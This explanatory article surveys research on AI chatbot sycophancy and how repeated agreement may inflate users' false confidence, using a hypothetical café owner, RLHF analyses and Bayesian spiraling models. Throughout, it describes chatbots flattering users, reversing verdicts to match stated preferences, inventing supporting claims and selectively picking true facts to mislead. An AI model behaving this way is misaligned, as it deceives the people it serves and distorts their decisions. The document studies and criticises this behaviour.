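# How repeated reliance on agreeable AI may distort a person's judgement

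## What is the worry, and what would count as distorted judgement?

Many people now ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for advice on health, money, work and relationships. These chatbots tend to agree with whoever is asking. Researchers call this sycophancy and have measured it in many models since the early 2020s. More recently, they have begun to study how sycophancy affects users, and in particular whether someone who consults an agreeable chatbot week after week ends up with a less accurate view of the world than they would otherwise have had.

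A hypothetical café owner wants to open a second shop. In the first week she describes the idea to a chatbot, which calls it promising. A week later she brings a forecast of 200 customers a day, which is optimistic for the street she has in mind. The chatbot tidies her spreadsheet but does not question the number. When her business partner objects to the rent, she tells the chatbot her side of the argument, and it replies that her frustration is understandable and that some partners struggle with growth. By the fifth week she is ready to sign the lease, thinks failure very unlikely and no longer raises the subject with her partner. None of the chatbot's replies contains an outright falsehood, but each takes her latest view as its starting point.

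We can't tell from this story whether the chatbot did any harm. The plan may be good, the partner may be timid, and people who spend five weeks on a plan tend to grow fond of it even without AI. But people often take personal matters to an adviser to get an outside opinion, as Cheng (2025) points out, and the café owner mostly got her own opinion back. Her experience is plausible, since *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In rare, extreme cases, the worry is delusion. Ordinary cases are harder to judge, so we first need to define some terms.

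### Sycophancy and its origin in training

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or praise its user beyond what the evidence warrants. A chatbot that endorses the café owner's forecast is not sycophantic if the forecast is sound. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only "inappropriate agreement", where the user's claim called for correction or at least a caveat. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) does not count politeness, warmth or appropriate empathy as sycophancy.

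Researchers disagree about which behaviours count as sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. The experts broadly accepted that agreeing with a user's position counts, even when a model does so through selective framing. They agreed much less about behaviour directed at the user as a person. They counted flattery but were divided over softened criticism and a comforting tone. The choice of definition can reverse a model's ranking. Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic on one that tests validation in personal advice.

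The usual explanation for sycophancy is how companies train their systems. A base model first learns to predict text from a large collection of writing. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a second model, called the preference model, learns to predict their picks. The developer then adjusts the assistant towards answers that the preference model scores highly. If people pick agreeable answers slightly too often, the preference model learns to score agreement more highly.

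*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad test of this explanation. All five assistants tested praised a text more when the user claimed to like it. The team also analysed 15,000 comparisons between answers, from a dataset Anthropic had collected for training, and found that whether an answer matched the user's views was among the better predictors of which one people chose. People were also more likely to choose truthful answers. But when users stated the most convincing misconceptions, the preference model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above one that fully corrected it 45% of the time.

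*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that a small bias among raters can grow into a large one in the finished model. In its idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the developer optimises, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim half the time, and agreeing answers score 0.2 higher than corrections. With β at 5, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of about 2.7, so the model agrees 73% of the time. If it had agreed only 2% of the time before training, the same process would raise that to about 5%, so the damage falls mainly where the model was already unsure.

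OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The users who tried the new version before launch had seemed to like it, but OpenAI began to withdraw it within days of launch.

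Approval is only part of the explanation, though. Bhattacharjee and colleagues re-examined three collections of human preferences and found only a weak preference for agreement, much of it in cases where agreement was right. In the Anthropic dataset, the chosen answer was the more agreeable of the pair in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable in 24.9%; the rest were ties. In a collection with raters from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference also depended on who did the rating. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters on a public site for comparing models favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while the five-country raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

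Some sycophancy also appears before any approval training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) followed five families of models from base model to release. Every base model already shifted its answers towards a claim in the prompt. Capitulation, where a model drops its answer because the user objects, even if the user gives no reason, appeared in post-training. Approval training therefore probably makes sycophancy worse, but companies could not remove sycophancy just by ceasing to ask people which answers they like.

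### Agreement bent towards the user, and slanted input

Sycophantic output changes with the user. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*. They asked 17 models whether various everyday choices were good or bad, 30 times per topic, and kept the topics on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. Then, in a new conversation, the user stated the opposite preference without arguing for it. Depending on the model, the verdict reversed in 5% to 56% of cases, and less often in more capable models. The user's preference was the only new information, so the reversals are hard to attribute to anything but sycophancy.

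Slanted input is AI output biased in a fixed direction, whatever the user believes. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant configured to argue one side, and a later survey found that their opinions had shifted. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports a similar shift across two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. According to Scientific American, most participants did not notice that their views had moved. Slant can also be unintentional. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), a model asked only to improve people's posts also systematically pushed the opinions in them towards "in favour".

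Sycophancy and slant affect a group's opinions differently. Suppose the café owner is optimistic about expanding, her partner is cautious, and each consults a chatbot separately. If the chatbot has a fixed bias in favour of expansion, both move towards expansion and their views end up closer together (convergence). If the chatbot is sycophantic, it reinforces her optimism and his caution, and their views end up further apart (divergence). A researcher who looked only at the average opinion could miss the divergence, because the two shifts would cancel out.

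### What counts as drift

Drift is error in a person's judgement that comes from using AI and grows with repeated use. To establish it, a researcher needs a standard of correct judgement and evidence that the AI's output caused the error, that the error grew with repetition, and that it tended in a particular direction.

If the café owner opens the shop, she can check her forecast by counting her customers. Her confidence is harder to check. Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. For example, about 80% of the things a well-calibrated person calls 80% certain prove true. Checking the café owner's calibration would require many judgements, not just her decision about one lease, because a plan with a 30% chance of success will sometimes succeed.

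Her quarrel with her partner has no answer that anyone could look up. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) starts from the same difficulty, that sycophancy is hard to measure "when there is no right answer to violate". One alternative is to check whether her judgements are consistent. If she approves of her own plan but would call it reckless coming from a stranger, something other than the facts is influencing her. Ye and colleagues describe a stricter test, which Atwell and colleagues proposed in 2025 for models. It compares how far a model shifts towards the user's view with how far an ideally rational reasoner would shift on the same evidence. The same comparison could work for users, although a person can be perfectly consistent and still wrong.

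Another substitute is the judgement of informed others. Cheng and colleagues took posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are at fault in a dispute, and selected those where human readers largely agreed that the writer was in the wrong. The models still endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of these cases, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. But the readers had heard only one side of each dispute, and crowds have prejudices too.

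Using a person's later regret as the standard for distorted judgement avoids imposing other people's values. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found users who had sent messages drafted by an AI and afterwards wrote things like "it wasn't me". But this standard fails in the worst cases, because someone whose judgement has moved far enough may never regret anything. For a matter like the quarrel, a convincing case would need several of these standards to agree.

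The distortion has to be caused by what the AI produced. The café owner might have grown just as confident writing in a notebook, so a study needs a comparison group, preferably one that also talks to an AI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing with the user. Both have the same instructions on tone and format.

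Drift requires growth, meaning that the error gets larger as the conversations add up. Someone who becomes overconfident in the first chat and is just as overconfident two months later has a problem, but it is not drift. The error also needs a direction, because random mistakes scatter around the truth and partly cancel out. Sycophancy should push people further in the direction they already lean, while slant should push them towards the AI's own bias.

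The experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) meets all of these requirements. Participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, which gave a firm standard for measuring bias. After each judgement, participants saw the answer of an AI that said "more sad" about 65% of the time. The share of "more sad" answers they gave before seeing the AI's rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. Participants who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased. Some kind of drift is therefore possible. But this AI was biased towards one answer regardless of what the participant believed, and a snap judgement about faces is very different from a decision about a lease.

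### Effects that resemble drift

A single wrong answer is not drift, because its effect does not build up over time. If a chatbot gives the café owner the wrong tax rate, she holds a false belief until her accountant corrects it.

One successful act of persuasion does not count as distorted judgement either. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans whose views on an economic question differed from the consensus among academic economists. ChatGPT had three rounds of conversation to persuade them while staying truthful. Anyone it convinced changed their mind because of an argument against their view, and moved closer to expert opinion. Sycophancy can influence people without any argument. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) makes a similar distinction, examining whether opinions change because of a model's bias and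 skill in argument or simply because of its agreeableness.

Loss of skill is a more serious related problem, but it is distinct from distorted judgement. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warned that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking and memory and encourage automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it, as Computer Weekly reported. People can lose a skill and still have an accurate picture of the world, as in Sharma and colleagues' example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The café owner, by contrast, may build spreadsheets as well as ever and still believe a bad forecast. The two problems overlap when she has lost the skill she would need to notice the error.

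Distorted judgement is hardest to distinguish from justified deference. People rightly rely on doctors, accountants and weather forecasts, and Glickman and Sharot found that people's judgements improved when they worked with an accurate AI system. Deference makes sense when the adviser's answer depends on the facts. Suppose the café owner thinks her plan has a 50% chance of being good. If a chatbot endorses 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, its endorsement should raise her estimate to 75%. If it endorses 95% of good plans and 90% of bad ones, the same endorsement should raise it only to about 51%. Because the wording is identical in both cases, she cannot tell from one conversation which kind of adviser she has.

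### Two questions

We first need to know whether the effects accumulate. If each conversation does a little harm that soon fades, agreeable AI is a nuisance, and an occasional second opinion would deal with most of it. If the harm builds, an effect too small to detect in one conversation could matter a great deal after a year, and short experiments will understate it. Sharma and colleagues argue that repeated distortions do compound, because people who act on false beliefs end up in circumstances that reflect those beliefs. This is plausible, but it still needs supporting measurements.

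Whether AI differs from human advisers matters just as much. People have long had flattering friends, employees and consultants, and if chatbots affect judgement in the same way, the main change is that everyone can now afford a flattering adviser. Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, suspects a more basic difference. She told Scientific American that advice from real people brings "social friction", which is unpleasant but teaches us something. The café owner met some of that friction from her partner in the third week, and by the fifth she had stopped asking him.

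## How could agreement add up to false confidence, even in a careful reasoner?

Several researchers have used mathematical models to examine whether a chatbot's praise could make even someone who weighs evidence perfectly overconfident, and not just someone gullible. In these models it can, mainly when she is mistaken about how the chatbot chooses what to tell her. The models don't show how often this happens to real people, but they do show the conditions under which agreement would build up into false confidence, and which measurements would miss it.

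### Updating by odds

These models mostly use Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs when new evidence arrives. The rule is simplest when written with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, 75% means 3 to 1, and 99% means 99 to 1. The reasoner multiplies her old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. For the café owner's more discerning chatbot, the ratio was 90% divided by 30%, or 3, so its endorsement should raise her confidence from 50% to 75%.

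Because likelihood ratios multiply, weak evidence builds up quickly when it all points the same way. A fact with a ratio of 1.5 raises a user's confidence from 50% only to 60%, but twelve such facts raise it to just over 99%, or odds of about 130 to 1. This calculation is valid only if the facts are independent of one another and she uses the right ratio for each. If a chatbot would have endorsed anything, the right ratio for its agreement is 1, and her confidence should not change. If she uses 1.5 instead, she becomes overconfident even though her arithmetic is correct.

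### Surer people, same average

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a person trying to work out a pattern from examples. After seeing some initial data, she gives each possible explanation, or hypothesis, a probability. She names one hypothesis to a chatbot, choosing at random in proportion to those probabilities, and the chatbot gives her a new example. An unbiased chatbot draws the example from the real world, whichever hypothesis she named. With enough of these examples, she ends up favouring the hypothesis that best matches reality. A sycophantic chatbot draws the example from what the hypothesis she named predicts, but she does not know this and updates her probabilities as though the example came from the world.

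Batista and Griffiths calculate the effect by averaging over every hypothesis she might have named and every example she might then have received. Here, p(h) is her starting belief in a hypothesis h, and p(d|h) is the probability of an example d under that hypothesis.

1. By Bayes' rule, her belief in h after seeing d is p(d|h) × p(h) / P(d). Here P(d) is how probable she thought the example was beforehand, taking all her hypotheses together.
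2. The chatbot draws its example from the hypothesis she names, and she names each one in proportion to her belief in it. Her actual chance of receiving d is therefore also P(d).
3. To get the average, multiply each possible new belief by the chance of arriving at it. The two P(d) terms cancel and leave p(d|h) × p(h). Over all possible examples p(d|h) adds up to 1, so the average is p(h), exactly where she began.

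Suppose that 60% of examples are A-type and 40% are B-type if hypothesis A is true, and the reverse if hypothesis B is true. A user who gives A a 60% chance will receive an A-type example 52% of the time, which raises her confidence in A to 69%. She will receive a B-type example 48% of the time, which lowers it to 50%. Weighted by how often each occurs, the two results still average 60%.

Individuals do not stay at 60%, though. Over many rounds, each person's belief settles on one hypothesis or the other, because whichever she leans towards is the one she names more often, and so the one that supplies more of her examples. Of 100 people who start at 60%, about 60 end up nearly certain of A and about 40 nearly certain of B. The truth plays no part in this. If B is true, 60 people who began with a mild hunch are now sure of a falsehood. Batista and Griffiths stress that this requires no confirmation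 bias and no wish to be right, only the belief that the examples came from the world. (They also ran an experiment on guessing number rules, in which users of an ordinary chatbot grew more confident and rarely found the rule.)

These 100 people would average 60% both before and after, so an average can hide drift completely. The drift would show up in how far each person moved in the direction she already leaned, or in calibration, since everyone is now almost certain and a large share of them are wrong.

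### A conversation in four steps

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models the conversation in more detail and lets the chatbot be sycophantic only some of the time. The user in the model wants to settle a question with two possible answers, such as whether a vaccine is safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

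1. The user voices an opinion, choosing at random in proportion to her current belief. Someone who thinks it 70% likely that the vaccine is safe will say so in about seven rounds out of ten.
2. The chatbot privately collects some relevant facts, two in the simulations. Each fact points to the true answer with probability 3/5 and to the false one with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. Usually or occasionally, depending on the setting, it does so sycophantically, with whatever claim will most raise her confidence in the opinion she just voiced, true or invented. Otherwise it picks one of its facts at random and reports it honestly.
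4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability of a sycophantic reply. Chandra and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Fanous and colleagues that measured this rate at 50% to 70% for the leading models of the time. That range is probably too high for invented claims, because in the same tests, which Batista and Griffiths also cite, models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases but changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%.

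In the model, the chatbot supports whatever view the user expresses and doesn't try to convince her of a particular answer. If she says that the vaccine is dangerous and a round later says that it is safe, the chatbot supports her both times. Any settled false belief comes from the exchange between them.

The team simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. The user always started at 50%. They counted a "catastrophic delusional spiral" whenever she reached 99% confidence in the false answer, even briefly. The trusting user assumes the chatbot is impartial, so she gives every confirming reply its full ratio of 1.5. She almost never spiralled when the chatbot really was impartial, but she did so significantly more often at π = 0.1 and half the time at π = 1. At π = 1 the replies carry no information about the world, and the outcome depends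 mostly on which opinion she happened to voice first. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, rebuilt the model with 50 rounds, counted only final beliefs, and got similar rates of 44.5% at π = 0.8 and 50.6% at π = 1.

This chatbot combines sycophancy with invention, so Chandra and colleagues also simulated one that invented claims at random, regardless of what the user had said. Some users of that chatbot spiralled too, but the sycophantic version misled more users at every value of π above zero. A random falsehood is as likely to weaken the user's mistaken belief as to strengthen it, whereas a sycophantic one always supports the opinion the user has just expressed.

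### Misleading someone with true facts

In Chandra and colleagues' model, trusting users spiralled less often when the chatbot could not invent anything. This chatbot reported only true facts but, when it was being sycophantic, still picked the fact that best suited the user. Trusting users therefore still spiralled more often as π rose, and significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot even at π = 0.1.

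Suppose that the vaccine is safe, that the user says in every round that she suspects it is dangerous, and that the chatbot always picks the more agreeable of its two facts. With likelihoods of 3/5 and 2/5, each fact has a 60% chance of pointing to safety and a 40% chance of supporting her suspicion. Both facts point to safety in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of rounds. In the other 64%, she hears a true fact that supports her suspicion. An impartial chatbot would give her one in 40% of rounds.

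If she trusts the chatbot, each supporting fact multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5 and each contradicting fact divides them by 1.5. The contradicting facts cancel some of the supporting ones, so she needs a little over 40 rounds on average, instead of twelve, to pass 99% confidence.

A user who knows the selection rule would weigh exactly the same replies differently. If the vaccine were dangerous, each fact would have a 60% chance of supporting her suspicion, and the chatbot would find a supporting one in 84% of rounds, compared with 64% if the vaccine were safe. A supporting reply therefore has a ratio of 0.84/0.64, or about 1.31. A contradicting reply has a ratio of 0.16/0.36, or about 0.44, because it means that both facts went against her suspicion. Contradicting replies are rarer than supporting ones, but each now counts for much more.

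| | Supporting reply (64 of 100) | Contradicting reply (36 of 100) | Odds after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting user | multiplies odds of danger by 1.5 | divides them by 1.5 | about 85,000 to 1 for the false suspicion |
| User who knows the rule | multiplies them by 1.31 | divides them by 2.25 | about 130,000 to 1 for the truth |

The user who knows the rule even learns faster than she would from an impartial chatbot, reaching 99% confidence in the truth after roughly 40 rounds instead of 60. Both users hear the same true statements, and the trusting user's only mistake is about how those statements reached her.

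A user who always voices the same opinion is at particular risk. In the full simulation, the user voices each opinion in proportion to her belief in it, which protects many people. Suppose the chatbot states only true facts but always picks them to support the opinion she voices. An undecided user who trusts it still drifts towards the truth on average, because more of the facts support the truth. The drift reverses once she is more than about 71% confident of the false answer, because she then voices it often enough for the chatbot's selection to outweigh that advantage. A few unlucky rounds at the start can push her past that point.

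The same arithmetic shows roughly how much sycophancy such a trap requires. If a truthful chatbot selects facts sycophantically less than about 42% of the time, even a trusting user who is nearly certain of the falsehood will drift back toward the truth. For a chatbot that invents claims, the figure is about 17%. The simulations count anyone who ever crossed the 99% line, so some of the spirals at low sycophancy rates must be temporary errors. These errors might still matter if the user cancels the vaccination on the day she crosses the line.

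### A user who expects sycophancy

A real user is unlikely to know the exact selection rule, so Chandra and colleagues also model an informed user, who knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it chooses them that way (π). She begins by treating every value of π as equally likely. After each reply, she updates her beliefs about the vaccine and the chatbot together.

This protects her well but not perfectly. PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, points out that the chart of her spiral rates has an axis that reaches only 1.5%, compared with 60% for the trusting user. Her rate is still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5. It falls again from 0.6 upwards, so she spirals more often with a moderately sycophantic chatbot than with an extremely sycophantic one.

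Much of this depends on how easily the user can detect that the chatbot is just agreeing with her. An undecided user voices both opinions over the first few rounds, so she can easily recognise a chatbot that agrees with both. She then stops giving weight to its replies and stays near 50%, having learned little but believing nothing false. A chatbot that sometimes contradicts her looks more honest, and it is, so she would be wrong to ignore it. If she knew π exactly, she should give a confirming reply from a chatbot that invents claims a ratio of 1.5 at π = 0, about 1.14 at π = 0.5 and about 1.02 at π = 0.9. At moderate rates, each confirmation still shifts her belief appreciably, and a chance run of them can shift it a lot before she has worked out how often the chatbot is just agreeing.

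When the two remedies are combined, so that an informed user talks to a chatbot limited to true facts, she spirals less often than a trusting user. But her rate of spiralling rises with π and is significantly above the impartial baseline from π = 0.2 upwards. Oddly, the truthful chatbot also misleads her more often than the one that invents facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truth is harder to detect than invention. That fits the worked example, where the truthful chatbot has to contradict the user in 36% of rounds and so looks much less like a flatterer.

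Chandra and colleagues compare this to "Bayesian persuasion", a 2011 result in economics. A prosecutor who controls which evidence a judge sees can raise the conviction rate even if the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. The comparison is apt, but a user with a correct model of the chatbot remains calibrated overall, so when she is 99% sure she is right 99% of the time. Probability theory therefore implies that, starting from even odds, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false answer is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considered possible. The danger to each informed user is small, though the researchers note that even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. The large effects in these simulations all occur in users who trust the chatbot more than they should.

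Konigsberg argues that informed users may still harm others. In his extension of the model, a user talks to a friend for ten rounds after finishing with the chatbot. Almost no informed users were deluded, yet they passed on 85% to 95% as much "contagion" as trusting users did. This measure compares the friend's average belief in the truth with what it would have been had the user talked to an impartial chatbot. It overstates the danger, because an informed user who has sensibly stayed at 50% has no knowledge to pass on, yet the friend's lack of it counts as contagion. Because the measure is an average, it also can't distinguish the friend of an undecided user from the friend of a user who is equally likely to be certain of the truth or of the falsehood.

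### Hearing one's own view back

Much of what a chatbot returns is the user's own material in better prose. The café owner guesses 200 customers a day, the chatbot puts the guess into a business plan, and a week later she reads "projected demand of 200 customers per day" and takes it for an independent estimate. If her original reason for optimism deserved a likelihood ratio of 1.5, it should have raised her confidence from 50% to 60%. If she counts it each time it appears, four appearances raise her confidence to 84%, even though she has no new evidence.

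Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, say the correct procedure is to trace every report to the observation behind it and count each observation once. They cite earlier work suggesting that people tend to neglect the correlation between their sources, and that an opinion can seem more widely shared when one person repeats it, even to listeners who know it is the same person. In their own tests, they gave two small language models a piece of evidence followed by eight reports that were labelled as merely passing it on. After ordinary training on the task, the models' estimates still moved by about as much as a shift from 50% to 73%. Special training removed around 90% of that movement. So the chatbot can double-count the user's view while she double-counts its replies.

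Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describe how such a loop could change belief over time. They measure belief as H, the logarithm of the odds, so that H = 0 means undecided and values further from 0 mean greater certainty. The user's scepticism pulls her belief back towards 0 with strength r, while feedback pushes it further in whichever direction she already leans. The strength of the feedback, a, is the product of how much the chatbot echoes her and how much she enjoys it. In the simplest version, with no tilt towards either answer, belief changes at the rate aH − 2r sinh H. The function sinh H is almost equal to H near 0 and grows much faster further out.

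Near the middle, the push is aH and the pull is about 2rH. If a is less than 2r, the pull is stronger and any stray conviction fades. If a is more than 2r, the middle is unstable, and belief moves to one side until the pull equals the push. With r = 0.5 and a = 1.5, for example, belief settles at 84% or 16%, depending on a slight initial leaning. Moderate outside evidence lowers a false belief for a while, but the belief recovers when the evidence stops. Evidence above a certain strength moves the user to the other side, where she stays.

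If belief behaves like this, the effects of small amounts of agreement do not simply add up. A little more flattery may have no lasting effect on one person but tip another into a conviction that a mild second opinion will not change. However, the feedback term is an assumption, and nobody has measured a or r in a person. Ghosh and colleagues also treat awareness of sycophancy as able to stop the feedback loop entirely, which is more hopeful than the simulations of Chandra and colleagues.

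The same double counting could happen across a population, because companies train AI systems on what people write and prefer, and people then consult those systems. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop can lock everyone into false beliefs. In the paper's model, a group of people and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps taking her own noisy measurements, which are correct on average. The AI learns what everyone believes and broadcasts a combined estimate. Each person treats that estimate as an independent source, although it already includes her own view.

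The outcome depends on (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ is the weight that each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. Everyone eventually finds the truth if the product is 1 or less, but the group never does if it is greater than 1, even though the measurements never stop. Measurements add a fixed amount of confidence in each round, while the loop multiplies the confidence already there, so later evidence can't correct early errors. With 100 people, this happens when both weights are just above 0.1. With one user and one AI, it happens only if at least one of them trusts the other more than itself.

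The evidence that this is happening is thin. Qiu and colleagues used a language model to simulate 100 people consulting an "authority" whose only information was the group's beliefs. On all four topics, the group converged on a fairly extreme view. They also analysed WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 167,062 users. The range of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages took a downward turn after new model versions arrived, as the lock-in hypothesis predicts. But over the whole period it fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users, and when the team tracked individual heavy users, only two of six measures declined significantly. They call the results early-stage evidence. Lock-in would also make people's views converge, whereas one-to-one sycophancy is expected to make them diverge.

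### Testing the assumptions

These models assume that influence runs in both directions. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) called this "bidirectional belief amplification" and reproduced it in simulations, though with a language model playing the user. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) found some support in the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions. The analysis predicted users' messages better when it allowed for influence from the chatbot's earlier messages. But this kind of analysis can't establish cause, and the sample included only people for whom things had already gone badly.

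A more doubtful assumption is that the chatbot is the user's only source of evidence. The café owner can also learn from walking down the street, reading her accounts and talking to her business partner. In the worked example, a trusting user always voices the same false suspicion to a truthful but selective chatbot. Seven facts from elsewhere would cancel the effect of five of its replies, provided nobody had selected those facts to please her. If the chatbot invented support every time, she would need five outside facts for every reply. On many topics, she could come across the smaller number in ordinary life. That is less likely if the topic is a private quarrel or a theory of physics that she has shown to nobody, or once she has stopped asking her partner.

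The simulations also run for up to 100 rounds on one fixed question, with two new, independent facts in every round. Few real questions have 200 relevant independent facts. A chatbot that runs out will start repeating itself, and a user who notices the repetition should stop updating. People also move on to other questions, so a false belief about one lease might never affect the next decision. Some questions are eventually settled by events, as when the shop opens and its owner can count the customers. However, a user who takes the chatbot's past agreement as proof of her own good judgement might carry her confidence from one question to the next, and none of these models covers that.

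The simulated users never check anything. Real users can look things up, but they may look up the wrong things. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) presents an economic model in which sycophancy arises without any reward for agreement, because users check answers less carefully when the answers confirm what they think. Checking this way would be nearly useless against Chandra and colleagues' fact-inventing chatbot. Every false claim it makes supports the opinion the user has just voiced, so someone who checks only the replies that contradict her will never catch one. Checking a random sample of replies would work much better.

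The most important assumption is that users trust the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoners as an upper bound on how well people could resist, but this holds only for the informed user. The trusting user reasons perfectly from a false premise, and an ordinary person who half-ignores chatbots could easily do better. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) models users who expect a certain amount of sycophancy and mentally subtract it. In this model, the usual level of flattery does no harm, because users recover whatever information the advice contains. Sycophancy distorts their choices only when it exceeds what they are used to, or when they do not expect it at all. In the paper's experiment with 1,500 people, advice from a measurably sycophantic AI brought the choices of opposite-leaning participants closer together, which is hard to reconcile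 with a population of trusting users.

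## How do people ordinarily rely on advisers, and do they learn to discount a bad one?

Agreeable AI can make people overconfident only if they give its agreement more weight than it deserves. Since around 1990, psychologists have run experiments on how much weight people give to advice, mostly from human advisers. People usually give too little weight to advice that differs from what they already think. This may not protect them from flatterers, because they tend to trust an adviser more when the adviser agrees with them. They are also poor at correcting misplaced trust unless they later learn the right answers.

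### Weight on advice

In a judge-advisor experiment, a participant (the judge) makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* lists some typical tasks, such as guessing when the Suez Canal first opened or what a person in a photograph weighs. Researchers then calculate how far the judge moved towards the adviser:

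weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the café owner expects 200 customers a day, her accountant says 120, and she settles on 176. She lowered her estimate by 24 of the 80 customers between the two figures, so her weight on advice is 24/80, or 0.3. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the accountant's estimate, and 1 would mean she adopted it.

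*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants gave advice an average weight of 0.32 when researchers described the adviser in a way that suggested low quality, 0.37 when the description was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested high quality. Their age, gender and culture did not affect that weight.

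If two people are equally well informed and make independent errors, the best weight is 0.5, because their errors partly cancel out. Suppose the new shop would attract 150 customers a day. The café owner's estimate was 50 too high and her accountant's was 30 too low. Their midpoint, 160, is 10 too high, while her final answer of 176 is 26 too high. Most people stop short of the midpoint, a habit that psychologists call egocentric discounting. They do this even with good advisers, so it is different from discounting an adviser because they expect bias.

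Underweighting advice reduces accuracy less than one might expect. If the person's and the adviser's errors are independent and of equal size, giving the advice a weight of w leaves, on average, (1 − w)² + w² of the person's original squared error. That is 50% at a weight of 0.5 and 58% at 0.3, so someone who moves only 30% of the way towards the advice still gets 84% of the available improvement. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* also found a modest loss: participants missed an average of 13% of the accuracy they could have gained. They kept favouring their own judgement even though they got feedback after every trial and, in one experiment, knew how they and the adviser compared.

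There are several explanations for egocentric discounting. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* mentions that people anchor on their first number, and that they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes it to confidence in one's first answer combined with low trust in the advice. A chatbot may weaken some of these causes, because it can give fluent reasons for almost any answer.

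People also keep track of who has advised them well. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people quickly form an opinion of an adviser and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. In their 2006 review of the field, Bonaccio and Dalal treated the weight people give to advice as only one outcome of taking it, alongside their accuracy and confidence afterwards, which are essential for studying sycophancy.

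### When the adviser agrees

Suppose the café owner says 200 and the chatbot also says 200. The denominator is then 200 − 200, or zero, so her weight on advice is undefined whatever her final estimate is. If the chatbot says 201 and she ends up at 205, her weight on advice is 5, which is meaningless on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard measure of reliance therefore can't detect the effect of flattery. Her estimate may not change at all, while her confidence that the shop will make a profit rises from 60% to 80%. To detect that rise, a researcher has to ask how sure she is before and after the chatbot answers.

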